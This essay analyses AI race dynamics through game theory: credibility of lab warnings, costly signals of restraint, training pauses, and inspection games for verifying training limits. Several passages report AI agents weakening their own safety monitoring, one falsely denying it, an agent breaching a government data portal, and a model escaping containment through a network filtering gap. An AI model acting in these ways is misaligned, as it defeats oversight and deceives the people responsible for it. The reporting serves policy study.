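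A lab's warning is less persuasive if its rival suspects it of announcing false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the next models are dangerous. The lab's tests raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if they are, and 10 per cent of the time if they aren't. If the rival trusts the lab to report honestly, a reported alarm raises its estimate to 67 per cent. If it thinks the lab would also announce an alarm in half of the cases where the tests found nothing, the same report raises its estimate to only 29 per cent. A rival that needs to be at least 50 per cent sure before it acts will then do nothing, even if the models are dangerous.

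The paper finds that a lab can damage trust in shared evidence without lying, by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. If a lab runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one alarm when nothing is wrong, so a rival that sees only the alarms learns little from them.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. For example, if a lab gains 1 from a successful false alarm and loses 2 if it is exposed, a false alarm is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one third. A rival that will soon have similar models can run the same tests, so the lab has little to gain from deceiving it. A rival that is years behind can't check and has more reason to be suspicious.

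This conflicts with the results on capabilities. A rival at about the same level is best able to check a warning, but in a decisive race the danger is also greatest when such a rival discovers how small the gap is.

### Why labs fail to act on warnings they believe

Besides the problem of disbelief, the early-warning model includes what its abstract calls a "hysteresis trap", in which labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

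In a simplified version, a lab gains 5p from running a safety project, where p is the probability of danger. It loses 1 if its rival runs one too, and 3 if it acts alone and falls behind. A lab will then join a rival's effort once p reaches 20 per cent, but won't start alone until p reaches 60 per cent. Between those levels, two labs that are already running safety projects will continue, as will two labs that are already racing. So if p rises from 10 to 50 per cent during a race, neither lab starts a safety project, although both accept the evidence and would be better off if they acted together.

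Even a visible but limited disaster, or "warning shot", might not bring about the cooperation that many people hope for. In the winner-takes-all model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such an event raises estimates of the potential damage but leaves the pressure to be first almost unchanged. It can even speed up the race if developers trust their own safety more than their rivals'. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it wins and 20 per cent if its rival does. The larger the damage it expects from a catastrophe, the more it has to gain by winning. The paper concludes that a warning shot would help only if it was severe enough to lead to new rules, such as liability for harm, that changed the payoffs.

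The exchange in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) fits this pattern. The labs had been warning of the dangers, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and he did not dispute the evidence.

An agreement would weaken the motive to exaggerate, because a warning would then slow both sides. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues for research transparency under a proposed US-China deal to regulate frontier AI jointly. Its author hopes the two countries could learn which lines of work are dangerous and stop pursuing them.

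### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI has disclosed evidence of this kind. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

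Rivals have some reason to believe these reports. The reports embarrass the company that published them, so it is unlikely to have invented them. OpenAI also left room for a harmless explanation, which a lab trying to frighten its rivals might not have done. Competitors that run similar agents can look for the same behaviour in their own records, so they can almost check the reports themselves.

However, OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and outsiders can't tell how many incidents it left out. Disclosure can also be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A firm could also publicise risks out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support industry-wide rules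 because common limits relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

Reports about danger can also reveal capabilities. An account of how an agent got around its monitoring shows competitors what the agent could do and what the company was using it for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that more openness about internal use would improve oversight and build trust, but accepts that details could expose private working methods to competitors. Such details could also help adversaries or misaligned models evade the safeguards. A lab deciding whether to publish must weigh the value of a credible warning against what the warning would reveal about the lab's progress.

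### What rivals can see of each other in 2026

Anyone can test a released model, so developers are not in the fully private setting of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

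Hardware comparisons give a different impression. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but Epoch AI also noted that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

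The three-month lag suggests close rivals, who in the models would cut safety in a decisive race, while the fourteenfold difference in computing capacity suggests a wide gap, which should let the leader be more careful. The hardware figure is the better guide if computing power mainly determines who makes the next advance, and the lag is better if followers can quickly copy the leader's methods. A short lag has the advantage that a follower warned of a danger could soon repeat the leader's tests and see the danger for itself.

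Both kinds of estimate miss what developers keep to themselves. In September 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Its rivals learned of the model's strength when OpenAI chose to tell them. Developers' aims can be just as hard to determine. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that the major US labs openly name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while China's leading labs speak of national leadership in AI by 2030. Inspections of training runs would reveal more, but they could also expose capabilities that the inspected side had good reason to hide.

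## Proving restraint through costly signals

A developer or state that does not want inspectors in its data centres can still try to show its intentions through its actions. A costly signal is an action whose cost may reveal the sender's type or change its later incentives, so it can be more credible than cheap talk.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could use costly signals of restraint if it were about to pull far ahead in AI. A rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States gained a "decisive strategic advantage", the lasting ability to get its way across every form of power. They do not assume that such an advantage is possible, because a state would also have to protect itself against disastrous retaliation, but a rival's fear of it could be enough to start a war.

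### A state that may soon dominate

In their model, chance first makes State A either restrained or aggressive. A knows its own type, but State B knows only the probability π that A is restrained. The game then has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does, the game ends.
3. If B stays peaceful, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

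Suppose the signal is a promise not to exploit the advantage, with a penalty of m for breaking it. The payoffs are then:

| | A, if restrained | A, if aggressive | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts a conflict | −c | −c | −c |
| B stays peaceful, A exploits | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| B stays peaceful, A refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each side loses c in a conflict. If A exploits B, B loses V_B, while A gains V_D if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Since V_B is larger than c, B would rather fight early than be exploited later. To illustrate the results, let c be 2, V_D be 8 and V_B be 10 (these numbers are invented).

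### Tying hands

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article on how states show that they are willing to fight. A state that ties its hands ensures that it will suffer if it later breaks its word, but loses nothing if it keeps it. The usual example is a public promise that would embarrass the government if broken. A state that sinks costs bears them now, whatever it does afterwards. Mobilising troops does some of each, because it uses up money at once and also changes what the state would gain from a war. Patell and Guest ask instead how a state can show that it will *not* use force.

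Suppose both types of A make the promise, and B attacks only if A fails to make it. An aggressive A later compares the V_D − m it gets by breaking the promise with the 0 it gets by refraining. With a penalty of 5, it would still gain 3 by breaking the promise, but with a penalty of 8 or more it would gain nothing. Patell and Guest prove that both types can pool on restraint if and only if m is at least V_D.

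B learns nothing about A's type in this equilibrium, but it stays peaceful because even an aggressive A would lose by exploiting its advantage. Neither type incurs the penalty, so A loses nothing by making a sufficiently strong promise, as long as A keeps it.

The equilibrium depends on how B would interpret silence. Neither type of A stays silent, so Bayes' rule does not determine what B should believe if A did. B must be suspicious enough to attack in that case, which with these numbers means believing that a silent A has at least a 20 per cent chance of being aggressive.

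Under the basic payoffs, there can be no separating equilibrium, in which only a restrained A makes the promise and B can tell the types apart. If B trusted anyone who made the promise, an aggressive A would make it too. It would then get the larger of V_D − m and 0, which is better than the −c it gets when B attacks.

The types can separate only if an aggressive A would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. Patell and Guest give one possible reason: if A waits, B may develop powerful AI of its own, and an aggressive government may fear this more than a restrained one does. If an aggressive A loses r by refraining, the types can separate when r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c. In the example, r must be at least 2 and the penalty at least 10.

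A promise that exposes the aggressive type needs a penalty larger than the 8 that was enough for pooling, and it leads to war whenever A is aggressive. If the aim is to avoid war, a promise that binds both types is better.

### Why sunk costs cannot separate the types

Now suppose that A gives up m at the start and never gets it back, for example by scrapping some of its weapons. A restrained A will give up at most 2 to avoid a conflict in which it would lose 2. An aggressive A will give up as much as 10, because it avoids the same loss and then gains 8 from dominance. The aggressive type can therefore copy any sacrifice the restrained type would make. This is true for any positive V_D, and adding r does not change it.

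Sunk costs can work for threats because the state that cares most about a dispute will usually pay the most to prove it. With restraint, the type that B fears most also has the most to gain from being trusted. Once A has paid, the money is gone whether or not A exploits its advantage, so the payment doesn't affect that choice.

Patell and Guest's appendices cover two further kinds of cost, both taken from the political scientist Kai Quek. A state pays instalment costs later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them by acting in a certain way. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, where the state recovers some of the cost if war comes. To signal restraint, A would instead have to recover the cost by not exploiting its advantage.

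| Signal | A bears the cost m if | Can it stop an aggressive A from exploiting its advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | it exploits | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk cost | it signals at all | No |
| Instalment cost | B stays peaceful, whatever A then does | No |
| Reducible cost | it exploits, or B attacks | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

The two signals that work both make exploitation worse for A than restraint. With reducible costs, A has already handed over the money, so nobody needs to be willing to punish A later. But if B attacks anyway, A loses its deposit as well as suffering the conflict.

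### How B's uncertainty helps

The hardest case for A is when B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest think it more realistic that B would have doubts. It might doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, that A is on course to get it, or that A would want to destroy B's independence.

An example that is not from the paper shows how much these doubts matter. If B loses 10 from exploitation and 2 from conflict, B stays peaceful without any signal as long as the chance of exploitation is at most 20 per cent. If A is certain to gain the advantage, the chance that A is aggressive must also be at most 20 per cent. If B thinks the advantage is only 40 per cent likely, the limit rises to 50 per cent, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

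| Chance that A gains a decisive advantage | B stays peaceful if the chance that A is aggressive is at most |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |

A signal then doesn't have to change B's beliefs as much. Suppose B starts out 60 per cent sure that A is aggressive. A has to bring that figure down to 20 per cent if the advantage is certain, but only to 50 per cent if the advantage is 40 per cent likely. Several individually weak measures might be enough for the smaller reduction. Reassurance may not have to last for ever either, since B may expect to catch up.

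By the same arithmetic, a signal can backfire. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the US could promise tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they note that the promise might imply such weapons are coming. Suppose B puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 40 per cent and the chance that A is aggressive at 45 per cent. The chance of exploitation is then 18 per cent, and B stays peaceful. If the promise lowers B's estimate of A's aggression to 30 per cent but raises its estimate of the advantage to 80 per cent, the chance of exploitation rises to 24 per cent and B attacks. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because such a promise is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

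The limits also depend on what a preventive conflict would involve. Patell and Guest mostly have a major war in mind, but if B could set A back by sabotage while losing only 0.5 in payoff, the 20 per cent limit would fall to 5 per cent. A B that stays peaceful because it has doubts is still in danger, since at the 20 per cent limit it accepts a one-in-five chance of its worst outcome.

### Power shifts and changing types

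Patell and Guest raise two objections to their own proposal. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful. This problem especially affects promises. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their country gained by it. Other governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer care how they treat it. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of just out-innovating its rivals, but Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be enough to make a promise credible.

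Patell and Guest's main reply is that A can put something valuable in escrow, where an independent third party holds it and A forfeits it by breaking the commitment. In principle, the deposit can be as large as necessary. But if A gets it back on a fixed date, an aggressive A can wait until then and strike the next day. They therefore suggest using computing power as the deposit. The US could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, so it would never need them back. If the US broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

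Setting the size of the deposit is harder. A deposit worth 3 per cent of a country's output today would be worth only 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could guard against this by destroying the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so that the state would have to strike both targets at once.

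The other objection, the type shift problem, is that signalling models usually assume a player's type stays fixed. But governments change, and people change their minds, perhaps most of all when dominance is within reach. If a restrained A has a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, B stays peaceful only if p is at most c/V_B, which is again 20 per cent in the example.

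Patell and Guest apply this limit to the pooling equilibrium, but a change of type alone would not upset it. If the penalty is larger than what an aggressive A would gain, an A that turns aggressive will still refrain. The limit does matter if the new leaders want dominance more than anyone foresaw, so that V_D rises above m. It can also matter in the separating equilibrium, where B's trust depends on having identified A as restrained. If the penalty is 11 and r is 5, an A that later turned aggressive would lose 3 by exploiting its advantage (8 − 11) and 5 by refraining, so it would break its promise.

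Regular diplomacy can help B notice such a change. A can also appoint officials with a record of restraint, although they too might change once they had much more power. Stronger legal checks depend less on individuals. For example, Congress could insist on being consulted before the US used force, but the requirement would have to be worded precisely. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A quick strike by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

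### Removing the option

Patell and Guest's most ambitious reply deals with both problems through "foreclosure guarantees", measures that make exploitation impossible or very difficult. A might build AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or that refuse to help anyone with an attack. It might also rely on "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. If B could be certain that such measures worked, A's type would no longer matter.

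B would need some technical way to check the systems it knew about and to look for secret ones. Even with good checks, other problems would remain. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A government might trick its own shields into detecting an attack that wasn't happening, and its enemies might trick them into missing a real one. A simpler rule, such as one that disables a weapon when it enters a certain country, would be harder to fool.

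Success also carries a risk, because a method that could lock in the behaviour of every future AI system could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones and prevent developers from correcting mistakes.

A less drastic proposal is automatic degradation, in which evidence of a first strike by A would lock or destroy some of A's key assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. Unlike with an active shield, A could still strike first, but it would incur a penalty. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was similar in that UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A larger penalty would make a false alarm more harmful to A.

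Patell and Guest do not claim that these measures would fully reassure a rival convinced of the worst. They regard escrow, shields and automatic degradation as speculative, and think the US is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

### OpenAI's pause

The same reasoning applies to a company that stops training, although the stakes are different. After the leaders of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, Berkowitz reported. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that they had only made "another bid for regulatory capture". Eight days after the endorsements, OpenAI had its own reason to stop training.

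On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run manually until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing.

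During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangements, which include offline environments for training and evaluation.

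A rival wondering whether OpenAI is a conditional or a racing type has to ask how likely each type would have been to pause in the same situation. After a failure like this, even a racing developer has good reasons to stop. It would not want its model to leak, its systems to be damaged or the government to step in. Suppose the rival starts with even odds, and consider these invented figures:

| Situation | Chance that a conditional type pauses | Chance that a racing type pauses | Rival's estimate, after a pause, that the developer is conditional |
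|---|---|---|---|
| After a containment failure | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| No incident | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| No incident, but a pause wins political favour | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The pause after a failure barely changes the rival's estimate, but continuing would have changed it much more. With the same figures, a rival that saw the developer continue would put the chance that it was conditional at only 20 per cent.

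The third row reflects doubts people raised at the time. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics said that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them while others were trying to catch up. Experts interviewed for the Russian business report *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (BFM.ru, 2026) doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time and suspected the pause was partly for publicity. Sacks's dare adds to the problem, because once everyone knows a pause is the test of sincerity, an insincere company has a reason to pause too.

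The eleven days were also a sunk cost, since OpenAI could not get them back whatever it did next. The worked game with two developers shows the same weakness that Patell and Guest found between states. Suppose a costly gesture would persuade a rival that would otherwise train to hold instead. This would raise a conditional developer's payoff from 1 to 4 and a racing developer's from 1 to 5, so the conditional developer would give up as much as 3 to make the gesture and the racing developer as much as 4.

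A pause can still separate the two types if it hurts a racing developer more, for example because it cares more about its lead. In Kydd's reassurance model, cooperation in the first round reveals that a state is benign for the same reason. But the pause can separate them only if the developer could have kept training. After the containment failure, neither type could safely have used those eleven days for ordinary training.

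Some of OpenAI's actions are better evidence of restraint because the failure did not strictly require them. The company said it would start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. It also disclosed that its automatic shutdown had failed. After an earlier breach, it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks in August and added monitoring that raised the computing cost of the monitored work by about 20 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The added computing is an instalment cost, but a racing developer that had just lost control of its agents might accept it too. Anthropic responded at the time that it did not need to slow down.

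In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was proactive and did not follow any security incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, compared with about an eighth for OpenAI's eleven days.

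If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic's delay belongs in one of the two lower rows of the table and is stronger evidence of the company's type than OpenAI's pause is. But a rival cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, or whether it hoped to influence legislation, for which the same essay made proposals. The delay also doesn't stop Anthropic from racing in January.

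Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Abandoning the wait would be embarrassing, which gives the company a small incentive to keep it. However, that incentive might be too weak if a rival were about to take a decisive lead.

A deposit that a developer would forfeit by training could do more. In the worked game, neither type ever gains more than 1 by training instead of holding. If both developers had deposits worth more than 1 at stake, each would do better to hold, whatever its type and whatever it believed about the other. If only one had made a deposit, it would hold while a racing rival pulled ahead. Enforcing the forfeit would also require detecting that the developer had trained.

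## Verification of training limits: when a rival's type stops mattering

A penalty for secret training deters nobody unless someone can detect the training. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote the exchange in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design for monitoring data centres.

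Vance's doubt combines two questions. One is whether China is carrying out a forbidden training run at a given moment, which is a hidden action. The other is whether it would do so if it expected to get away with it, which depends on its hidden type. Inspectors can directly check only the first. An agreement can still work without an answer to the second if cheating is risky enough that even a racing type prefers to hold.

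### The inspection games of the 1960s

Researchers first worked out the mathematics of inspection for nuclear tests. According to O'Neill's survey, talks on a complete test ban stalled in the early 1960s because the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Since earthquakes can look like underground explosions, an inspector with a small quota had to decide which tremors to investigate. Dresher (1962) modelled this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US military.

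Such models are now called inspection games. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define them as models in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, is meeting a legal obligation it may want to violate. They date the first phase of this research, which concentrated on the test ban, to 1961–1968.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains and extends Dresher's game, in which the inspectee can violate once, at a time of its choosing, and sees every inspection. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee gets 1 for a successful violation, −1 for being caught and 0 for complying. If the inspector chooses the period by tossing a fair coin, the inspectee can expect 1/2 by waiting and violating in the second period only if the inspection was used in the first. The inspector does better to inspect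 in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspectee then expects only 1/3, whether it violates at once or waits.

With n periods and m inspections, the inspectee's expected gain is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. If ten suspicious tremors occurred in a year, the gain would be about 0.48 with three inspections and 0.04 with seven. On these invented numbers, the gap between the Soviet and American positions mattered a great deal.

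Von Stengel's extension allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts that together yield enough nuclear material for a bomb. The inspector's best plan still depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector does not need to know which violations it has missed. This would help against a developer that split a forbidden training run into many smaller jobs.

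Both sides randomise in these games, because being predictable would put them at a disadvantage. If the inspectee were certain to comply, the inspector would save its visits, and the inspectee would then want to cheat. Some cheating therefore remains. In 1966 Michael Maschler, who also worked on the disarmament project with Aumann, showed how to remove most of it. If the inspector commits in advance to its random plan, the inspectee complies for as long as inspections remain. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership".

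### Detection in the hold/train game

The two developers in the worked game now monitor each other. If one trains while the other holds, there is a probability d, the detection probability, that the holder discovers the run early enough to respond. If it does, it trains too, and both get 1. The time available to respond shrinks as computing power grows.

| Outcome for a developer | Conditional type | Racing type |
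|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4 | 4 |
| It trains, its rival holds | 3 − 2d | 5 − 4d |
| Both train | 1 | 1 |
| It holds, its rival trains | d | d |

If d is below 1/4, then 5 − 4d is more than 4, and a racing type trains even if it is sure that its rival will hold. But weak verification can still change what a conditional type does. Let q again be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is worth 4q + d(1 − q), and training is worth (3 − 2d)q + (1 − q). Holding is therefore at least as good when

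q ≥ (1 − d)/(2 + d).

As long as racing types train, q cannot exceed the probability that the rival is conditional. The required probability is 0.50 without verification and falls to 0.36 when d is 0.2. Monitoring helps by making cheating less profitable and by reducing the harm to a side that holds while its rival cheats.

In the earlier example with independent types, each developer was conditional with probability 0.45 and restraint was impossible. A detection probability of just 0.07 would allow conditional types to hold, but would not deter any racing types.

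Once d reaches 1/4, there is an equilibrium in which every type holds, whatever the prior. Even two developers that are certain to be racing types can keep the agreement, because their game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which neither gains by being the only one to break it.

However, universal training also remains an equilibrium for any d below 1. If the rival is going to train anyway, holding is worth only d, while training is worth 1. Developers therefore still need some confidence that the other will hold. For a racing type, the trust threshold is (1 − d)/(3d):

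| Detection probability (d) | A conditional type holds if q is at least | A racing type holds if q is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Never holds |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | Never holds |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

At exactly 1/4, the slightest doubt about the rival would make a racing type train. At 0.8, the two types behave almost identically.

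The 1/4 figure depends on how much a racing type would gain from a secret run. If its payoff from training undetected against a holder is T, the required detection probability is (T − 4)/(T − 1). Raising T from 5 to 10 raises the requirement to 0.67. Verification can also reduce T by slowing secret runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verification should aim to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. If the delay brought T down to 4, a racing type would no longer gain by cheating, even if nobody could detect it.

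The required detection probability also depends on how the injured side responds to a violation. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, thought the risk of detection would probably not deter a potential violator unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He distinguished measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. In the worked game, the injured side only restores the race. If it also imposed a penalty worth 4, the required detection probability would fall from 1/4 to 1/8. If it did nothing, even certain detection would not deter a violator.

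Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse a similar game between two major powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth U, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe, which a race causes with probability P. If there is no catastrophe, the first side to cheat wins with probability w. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

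U × (1 − P) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider U = 1.5 and P = 0.1 reasonable, in which case w has to stay below 0.74. Suppose that an undetected cheat always wins and a detected one has an even chance of winning. If d is the probability of detection, then w = 1 − d/2, so d must be more than about 0.52. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, d must be more than about 0.89.

### The cost of false alarms

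A high detection probability means little by itself, since a system that always reported a violation would never miss one. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, makes this objection to the ratings US intelligence used in 1979, which classed verification as "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90 per cent of the time. Judging a system also requires its false alarm rate, the chance that monitors wrongly report a complying party.

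Suppose each developer's monitoring has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and an alarm on either side ends the agreement. If both hold, the agreement survives with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Holding is then worth about 3.71 instead of 4. A racing type that cheats still gets 5 − 4d, because it can ignore a false alarm about its honest rival and keep its advantage. The detection probability needed to deter it therefore rises from 0.25 to about 0.32. (If the cheat could not ignore that false alarm, for example because a joint body published it, about 0.29 would be enough.)

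| False alarm rate on each side | Chance that an agreement between two honest sides collapses | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.52 |

### What a single alarm proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring detects 80 per cent of violations and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If an alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of cheating as

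0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

The same alarm would raise a prior of 1 per cent to only about 14 per cent, and a prior of 50 per cent to 94 per cent. Two governments with different priors could therefore reasonably disagree about what the alarm proves.

If the probability that the rival is cheating is 64 per cent, it isn't clear that the developer should respond to the alarm. Ending the agreement gives it a payoff of 1. Ignoring the alarm and continuing to hold gives it 4 if the rival is honest and 0 if not, an average of 1.44. The developer does better by ignoring the alarm unless the probability of cheating is at least 75 per cent. But a racing type that expects its rival to ignore alarms has no reason to hold.

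The difficulty is greatest in the equilibrium where every type complies. Every alarm there is false, so a developer that responds to one ends a good agreement over what it knows to be an error. Yet the equilibrium depends on rivals expecting it to respond. One solution is to make the response automatic or to commit to it in advance, much as Maschler's inspector commits to a plan.

Another solution is a second, independent check. If it has the same error rates as the first and also raises an alarm, the probability of cheating in the example rises from 64 to 97 per cent. A rule that requires both alarms would detect 64 per cent of violations, well above the rate needed in the game, and would wrongly report one honest developer in 400.

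The second check has to be possible. Ruckle (1992), in *Inspection in Arms Control*, expects a violator to keep inspectors away from the evidence with excuses such as closed airports or epidemics, and to dispute whatever they find. One answer is to count a blocked inspection as a violation. His example of a dispute is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. American officials insisted for years that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union denied this until its foreign minister admitted the violation. A similar delay could make the discovery of a secret training run useless.

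If each side decides case by case whether to make an accusation, better verification can make an alarm less conclusive. In O'Neill's model, the inspectee's gain from successful cheating is its hidden type. It decides whether to cheat, and an observer sees a signal of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse. He compares two verification systems:

| | Original system | Improved system |
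|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signal if the inspectee cheats | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" signal if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it cheats, in equilibrium | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it has cheated, after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it has cheated, after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

The improved system is better in both respects, but it leaves the observer less sure what to believe after a "guilty" signal. Most types no longer dare to cheat, so a larger share of "guilty" signals are false alarms. In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials called for verification that would leave little ambiguity. O'Neill thinks this was the wrong test, because some of the ambiguity came from successful deterrence.

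In another of his examples, a better system even increases cheating slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, though both sides still prefer it. The observer can avoid many false accusations by being more cautious, and the inspectee takes advantage of that caution.

For the same reason, strong verification makes compliance less informative about a rival's type. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that its rival is conditional. If d is 0.2 and only racing types train, a period without an alarm raises that estimate to about 51 per cent (ignoring false alarms). If d is 0.8 and every type holds, the estimate stays at 45 per cent however long the rival complies, so the developer can rely on the agreement but learns nothing about what its rival would do without inspections.

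### Finding the chips

Nobody has measured d, the probability of detecting a violation, for AI, but several reports describe possible ways to detect violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of computing power are what their owners claim and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A racing type would choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. If monitors would detect 96 per cent of violations in known data centres but only 20 per cent in hidden ones, the relevant value of d is 0.2, and the racing type trains.

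Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center where they are used. Owners of existing chips would declare their locations, and inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and check a random sample against a registry. This needs little new technology, but inspectors would need a great deal of access. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible within a year.

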